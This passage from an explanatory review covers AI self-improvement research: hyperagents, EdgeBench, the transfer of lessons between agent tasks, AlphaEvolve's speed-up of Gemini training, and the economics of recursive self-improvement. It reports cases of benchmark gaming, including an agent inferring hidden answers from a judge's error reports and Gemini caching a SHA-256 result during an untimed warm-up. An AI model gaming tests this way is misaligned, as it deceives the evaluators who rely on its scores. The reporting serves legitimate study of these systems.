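But the size of the gain is hard to interpret, because the first task agent again scored zero for using the wrong format, and the score can jump once a meta agent fixes that. The runs that transferred only the task agent are consistent with this, as one reached 0.56 and two stayed at zero. A meta agent that has learned to investigate why every answer fails would have a large advantage until the format is right, and a much smaller one afterward. The cycles also don't guarantee equal compute, since a changed meta agent can make more model calls in each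 one.

A fairer test would give both meta agents a grader that already works. The researchers gave a transferred meta agent ProofAutoGrader, an existing grader designed by people. After 200 cycles, the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. They report no matching run with the original meta agent, so it is unclear how much the earlier experience contributed.

### Do the gains accumulate?

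In the tests with k = 50, the meta agent couldn't change any further. The researchers also let hyperagents keep editing both parts for 200 cycles on the grading task. Those that started with a transferred hyperagent reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those that started from scratch. The difference, three more correct grades out of 100, isn't statistically significant.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues present this as a sign that improvements can accumulate across runs, and point out that gains are harder to make at higher scores. But the transferred meta agents had already produced a median score of 0.630 after 50 cycles, without editing themselves further. Another 150 cycles in which they could edit themselves freely added almost nothing. The earlier experience seems to have helped the agents get sooner to a level they would have reached anyway.

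For the gains to compound, the advantage would have to keep growing from run to run, but the researchers tested only one such step. They also say that progress levels off within a few hundred cycles and that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

Another experiment let the hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run, they wrote a version of a well-known formula that balances high scores against rarely tried options. With these rules, the average test score across reviewing and robotics was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule, but none of these differences is statistically significant.

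Most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's measured gain comes from a better program around a fixed model, and many of its edits reproduce things human engineers had already built. Hyperagents add good evidence that a program can also become better at improving other programs, at least once. Neither system can make the underlying model more capable, so better code can only bring out more of what the model can already do.

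## EdgeBench and AlphaEvolve: reuse in AI research and model training

Agents could get past that limit by helping to build better models. Much of this work consists of long projects in which someone repeatedly changes a program, runs an experiment and reads the result. Two studies from 2026 tested whether agents get better at such projects through their own experience. One tested for improvement within a single project, and the other also tested for it across projects.

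### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes 134 tasks from ByteDance's Seed team, each built to keep an agent working for at least 12 hours. They include software engineering, scientific data analysis, formal proofs and games. The agent edits files and runs its own tests in one workspace. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or a diagnosis.

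A longer run also gives an agent more chances to get lucky, so the researchers compared two ways for Claude Opus 4.8 to spend 12 hours on each of 17 tasks. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files, its conversation and all the feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points out of 100, and the best attempt on each task averaged 36.1.

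Direct retries can't explain that difference, so something the agent kept from its earlier hours helped it later. But the continuous agent kept its half-finished program as well as its experience. If a task takes five hours of building, no number of two-hour attempts will finish it, so some of the 6.9 points may come from saved work rather than anything the agent learned. The two conditions also had equal time, but not necessarily equal compute.

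The result doesn't show whether solving one task helps the agent with the next. Every run began with the original task files and an empty history, and the model's weights never changed, so the agent carried nothing from one of the 17 tasks to another.

In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational wave ever detected, using the raw detector data. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 in 12 hours. It made 224 submissions, but only 27 raised that score by at least 0.1 points. The biggest jump came in the fifth hour, after the agent had learned from the judge's separate scores for each part of the analysis that its model of the two merging objects was the main weakness.

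How an agent keeps its history also matters. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 did better with a context window of one million tokens than with one of 200,000, although it could keep notes in files in both cases. The lead was 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, so the larger window helped from early on, but its advantage did not increase as the history grew.

Agents can also use feedback to score well without solving the task. While developing the benchmark, the researchers saw an agent work out the hidden answers to a fluid-dynamics task from the errors that the judge reported over more than 400 submissions. Its table of answers earned a perfect score, while the best submission that used physics scored 0.165 out of 1. The researchers revised or removed the tasks where they found such problems.

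### Reading the learning curve

Individual runs are uneven, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all 134 tasks, however, each of the five models they tested follows a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S(t) is the average best score after time t. S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which the curve reaches half that ceiling, and β sets how sharply it rises around t_mid.

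For Opus 4.8, the formula comes within 0.2 points of every published average with S_max = 55, t_mid = 50 minutes and β = 1. These are round values chosen here for easy arithmetic, not the researchers' fitted values. After two hours, the formula gives 55 / (1 + 50/120) = 38.8.

| Hours | Reported score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 45.5 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 48.3 |
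| 8 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 50.8 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 51.4 |

If β were larger, the score would rise more slowly at first and more steeply later. With β = 2, it would be 11 instead of 18 after 25 minutes, and 44 instead of 37 after 100 minutes.

The curve is S-shaped only on a logarithmic time axis, where each doubling of time takes up the same width. On an ordinary time axis, the agent keeps improving but its gains shrink. With these values, it has 30 points after the first hour (including whatever the model could do at the start), then gains 9 in the second and 4 in the third. Another 12 hours after the first 12 would add less than 2 points.

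Zhu and colleagues explain the shape with a model in which a task consists of many small parts, and each solved part makes others easier to solve. If x is the share of the attainable score that the agent has already earned, then

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

In this model, solutions within a task build on one another, so progress starts slowly, speeds up as the agent solves more, and slows again as it runs out of things to solve.

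The fit alone is weak evidence for that explanation. The curve's typical error is 0.390 points, only slightly lower than the 0.404 for a Weibull curve, the kind that independent retries would produce. The researchers say the data can't separate several candidate curves, and they prefer theirs partly because it matches their account of how agents learn. The comparison with separate attempts is much better evidence that experience matters.

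EdgeBench also measures how much models gain in their first two hours on 18 tasks where they all start with similar scores. That gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Newer models evidently learn faster within a task, but they got this ability from their developers' training, not from an archive that earlier agents passed on.

### Keeping the solution but erasing the experience

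In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) separate saved work from experience. They tested seven models on 36 tasks that involve training models, speeding up software, solving puzzles and programming graphics chips. In each task, the agent improves a program that works but is deliberately slow or weak. The score runs from 0 to 1 and compares the agent's final version with the starting program and an expert's solution.

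For the test within a task, the researchers continued each run from a point near its middle with two agents. Both started from the same partly improved program, but one kept its experience while the other lost the conversation, its notes and the comments in the code. The researchers compared only the next version that each agent saved, because the second agent might soon have rediscovered what it had lost.

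Over 32 tasks, experience raised that next version's score for six of the seven models, by 0.036 (Opus 4.7) to 0.145 (LongCat-2.0). Kimi-K2.7-Code lost 0.013 on average, mostly because a few of its versions were unfinished and scored zero, but it still did better with its experience on 17 tasks and worse on 10. So agents benefit from what they remember, separately from the program they have already written.

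Often the benefit was that the agent didn't repeat a mistake. In a sorting task, GPT-5.5 had found that one method scored poorly and dropped it, but the copy without that memory immediately tried it again.

The same mechanism can also make a mistake permanent. On a cryptographic calculation for graphics chips, DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried the stronger of two algorithms once, found it slow and gave it up. The agent that remembered this stayed with the weaker algorithm, and the agent that had forgotten it overtook the first by trying the stronger one again and implementing it correctly. The early measurement was probably accurate for the first version of the code, but the agent that remembered it took it to mean that the algorithm itself was slow.

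Another task was to damage an image classifier by changing as few of its stored bits as possible. Both copies of GLM-5.2 had the same key idea, but the copy with memory kept refining the approach it had already chosen, while the copy without it tried a bolder variant and did clearly better. The copy with memory had settled on an approach too early. This is a different problem from the outdated memories discussed earlier, because nothing in the world had changed.

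### From one research task to another

The study also tests whether experience helps with a different task:

1. Each model attempted all 36 tasks three times without any lessons.
2. The researchers chose one source task in each of the four categories. Each model read the record of its own best run on that task and wrote a file of lessons about what had worked, what had failed and what to do in future.
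3. The model then made three new attempts at other tasks in the same category. It received the lessons file but nothing else from the earlier run.
4. The researchers compared these attempts with the original three.

They used 19 target tasks on which every model had room to improve. The table shows the average change in score:

| Model | Average of three attempts | Best of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
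| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.093 | +0.071 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.063 | +0.022 |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.040 | +0.067 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | Positive | No gain |
| Opus 4.7 | +0.001 | +0.038 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.017 | +0.003 |
| LongCat-2.0 | −0.021 | −0.046 |

The study gives Kimi's results only in a chart. Five of the seven models improved on average, though Opus barely improved. LongCat had gained the most from experience within a task but lost the most when it carried lessons to another task, so the two abilities evidently differ.

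The way the researchers chose the target tasks probably inflates these gains a little. They dropped any task on which some model averaged 0.95 or more without lessons, then used the same attempts as the baseline. This removes some lucky baseline runs but keeps the unlucky ones, so new attempts would tend to score slightly higher even with an empty lessons file. The study also didn't test generic advice as a control, although such advice helped a lot in EvoMem's circle-packing test.

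DeepSeek's lessons were mostly about working carefully, by checking the constraints, verifying each result and returning to an earlier version when a change failed. Without the lessons, 13 of its 57 attempts at the target tasks scored zero, and with them none did. If those 13 attempts had each scored about 0.41 instead, that would account for its whole gain.

One of its lesson files came from a task in which the agent had to choose training examples for a small language model. An early test on 50 prompts seemed to show an improvement from 0.48 to 0.52, and the agent spent six rounds trying to reproduce it. A test on all 541 prompts then showed that the improvement was noise. The file includes the advice to find out how noisy a test is before trusting it. When DeepSeek used this file on a task about running a language model for many users at once, its average score rose by 0.26. As in the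 studies of programming and customer service, a way of working helped with a new problem that the old solution could not have solved.

More specific tactics could mislead the model. Opus 4.7 had learned from its source task to store results for reuse. It then spent six rounds applying this to a program that compares pairs of words, but nearly every pair was new, so there was almost nothing to reuse.

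Gemini carried over a way of cheating, "semantic mocking", that it had recorded as a useful technique. On a task about speeding up SHA-256, a standard calculation that produces a short fingerprint of a file, it computed the fingerprint during the untimed warm-up and returned the stored answer during the timed run. Its best score on that task rose by 0.620, although it had not made the calculation any faster. Spread over 19 tasks, this false gain adds 0.033 to Gemini's average, so counting it as zero would turn the +0.003 in the table into a loss of about 0.03.

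Li and colleagues also gave three models the whole workspace from the source task instead of a lessons file. The lessons had raised the models' average score by 0.035, while the workspaces lowered it by 0.007. Lessons from another model did not help either. GLM gained 0.040 with its own lessons but lost 0.012 with LongCat's, and LongCat did worse with GLM's lessons than with its own. The Recuris archive, however, helped models that had no part in building it, so whether lessons transfer between models may depend on how they are written and when the agent sees them.

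All of this concerns a single step, from one source task to one target, so it doesn't test whether gains compound.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve's results have been reused well beyond the program database described in an earlier section. The system runs on Google's Gemini models, and some of the code it found was used in training Gemini.

Training a language model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. A chip can't hold a whole table in its fastest memory, so the software cuts the table into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the table's shape. Google's engineers had written rules for choosing the tile size. AlphaEvolve searched for better rules and scored each candidate by how fast the multiplication ran. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the new rules made the multiplication 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's overall training time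 by 1%.

The gap between 23% and 1% suggests that the operation took up about a twentieth of the training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it instantaneous, training would have been only about 5% shorter.

In this case a model did help produce its successor, but its discovery was not built into the successor. The new code only reduced training time by 1%, which does not by itself make the successor a better programmer. For that, Google would have to use the saved time on something that improves the model, such as more training.

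Even then, we can't tell from one saving whether the loop sustains itself, because that depends on the savings that follow. Suppose the first saving is 1% and each new model finds another. If each saving is half the size of the one before (1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on), the total never exceeds about 2%. If every model finds 1%, progress continues at a steady rate. The loop speeds up only if the savings keep growing, say from 1% to 1.5% and then 2.25%.

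People also do much of the work in each round, and writing a good scoring program can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer it towards valid solutions.

Researchers had a similar experience when they used AlphaEvolve to design *probes*, small programs that read a model's internal activity. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap in test error between a simple design and the best possible one. The researchers usually designed the task, did a small run, checked the results on data that the search had not used, worked out why those results were worse, and then did a larger run, which brought new technical problems to fix. AlphaEvolve automated the search, but people still chose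 the problem and decided whether to trust the results.

### When would the loop sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general condition. In the paper, A is *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises as the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls. Ȧ is the rate at which A improves, and C is the capabilities of AI models. The paper calls an acceleration *self-sustaining* if progress keeps speeding up while outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers and the compute for training, stay the same.

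The condition uses *elasticities*. The elasticity of Y with respect to X, written ε(Y, X), is the percentage change in Y when X rises by 1%. Efficiency shows a self-sustaining acceleration if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term covers the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. Past discoveries can provide tools for further work, but they also leave fewer easy ideas to find. The second term is the AI loop, in which better algorithms make models more capable, and those models help find better algorithms.

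Suppose that a 1% gain in efficiency makes models 0.5% more capable, and that a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.8%. The feedback loop then contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the first term is 0.3, the total is 0.7. Because this is below 1, efficiency would still grow, but by a smaller percentage each year unless someone added researchers or compute.

In these terms, AlphaEvolve's result shows that the path from capabilities to efficiency exists. It can't show how strong the path is. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At that average pace, efficiency rises by 1% about every four days, so AlphaEvolve's saving equals roughly four days of ordinary progress. (Progress on such a small model may overstate progress on the largest ones.)

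To estimate the strength of the loop today, they measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by about 2.4, compared with about 4 for a 15% gain.

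They conclude that AI development is probably not in a self-sustaining acceleration now, but call the calculation rough. They also see ample evidence that the return per point has been rising lately, so they don't rule out that AI development could soon cross the threshold. Firmer estimates would need figures that AI companies mostly keep private, including how fast their algorithms improve and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

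The elasticities can also fall as progress continues. If AI speeds up programming but a shortage of chips still delays experiments, each further gain in programming speed adds less to progress. The same happens if people have to choose every problem and check every result, as they did with AlphaEvolve. Li and colleagues provide some evidence of such a limit. Of the 252 best solutions in their study, only 3 used an approach they judged to be new, while 111 mainly combined several known techniques and 16 exploited weaknesses in the scoring. Combining known techniques can produce large gains, but agents that rarely find new techniques depend on people to supply them.

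Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI could become very good at the kind of problem that AlphaEvolve handles, where a program can score every attempt, without improving as much at other work. Progress on benchmarks of such problems could accelerate with little effect on the wider economy. And if AI sped up only some kinds of algorithmic improvement, the others could slow the whole loop.

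Anthropic, which develops Claude, has reported that it found no sustained twofold speed-up in progress attributable to AI. This fits the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, but it doesn't establish whether AI is causing a self-sustaining acceleration. A company whose AI took over half of the routine work might double its pace once and then get no faster, while a self-sustaining acceleration that had only just begun might not yet have doubled the pace. To distinguish these cases, a company would have to show whether each new model raises the pace of research by more than the last one did, after allowing for the people and chips added in the meantime.
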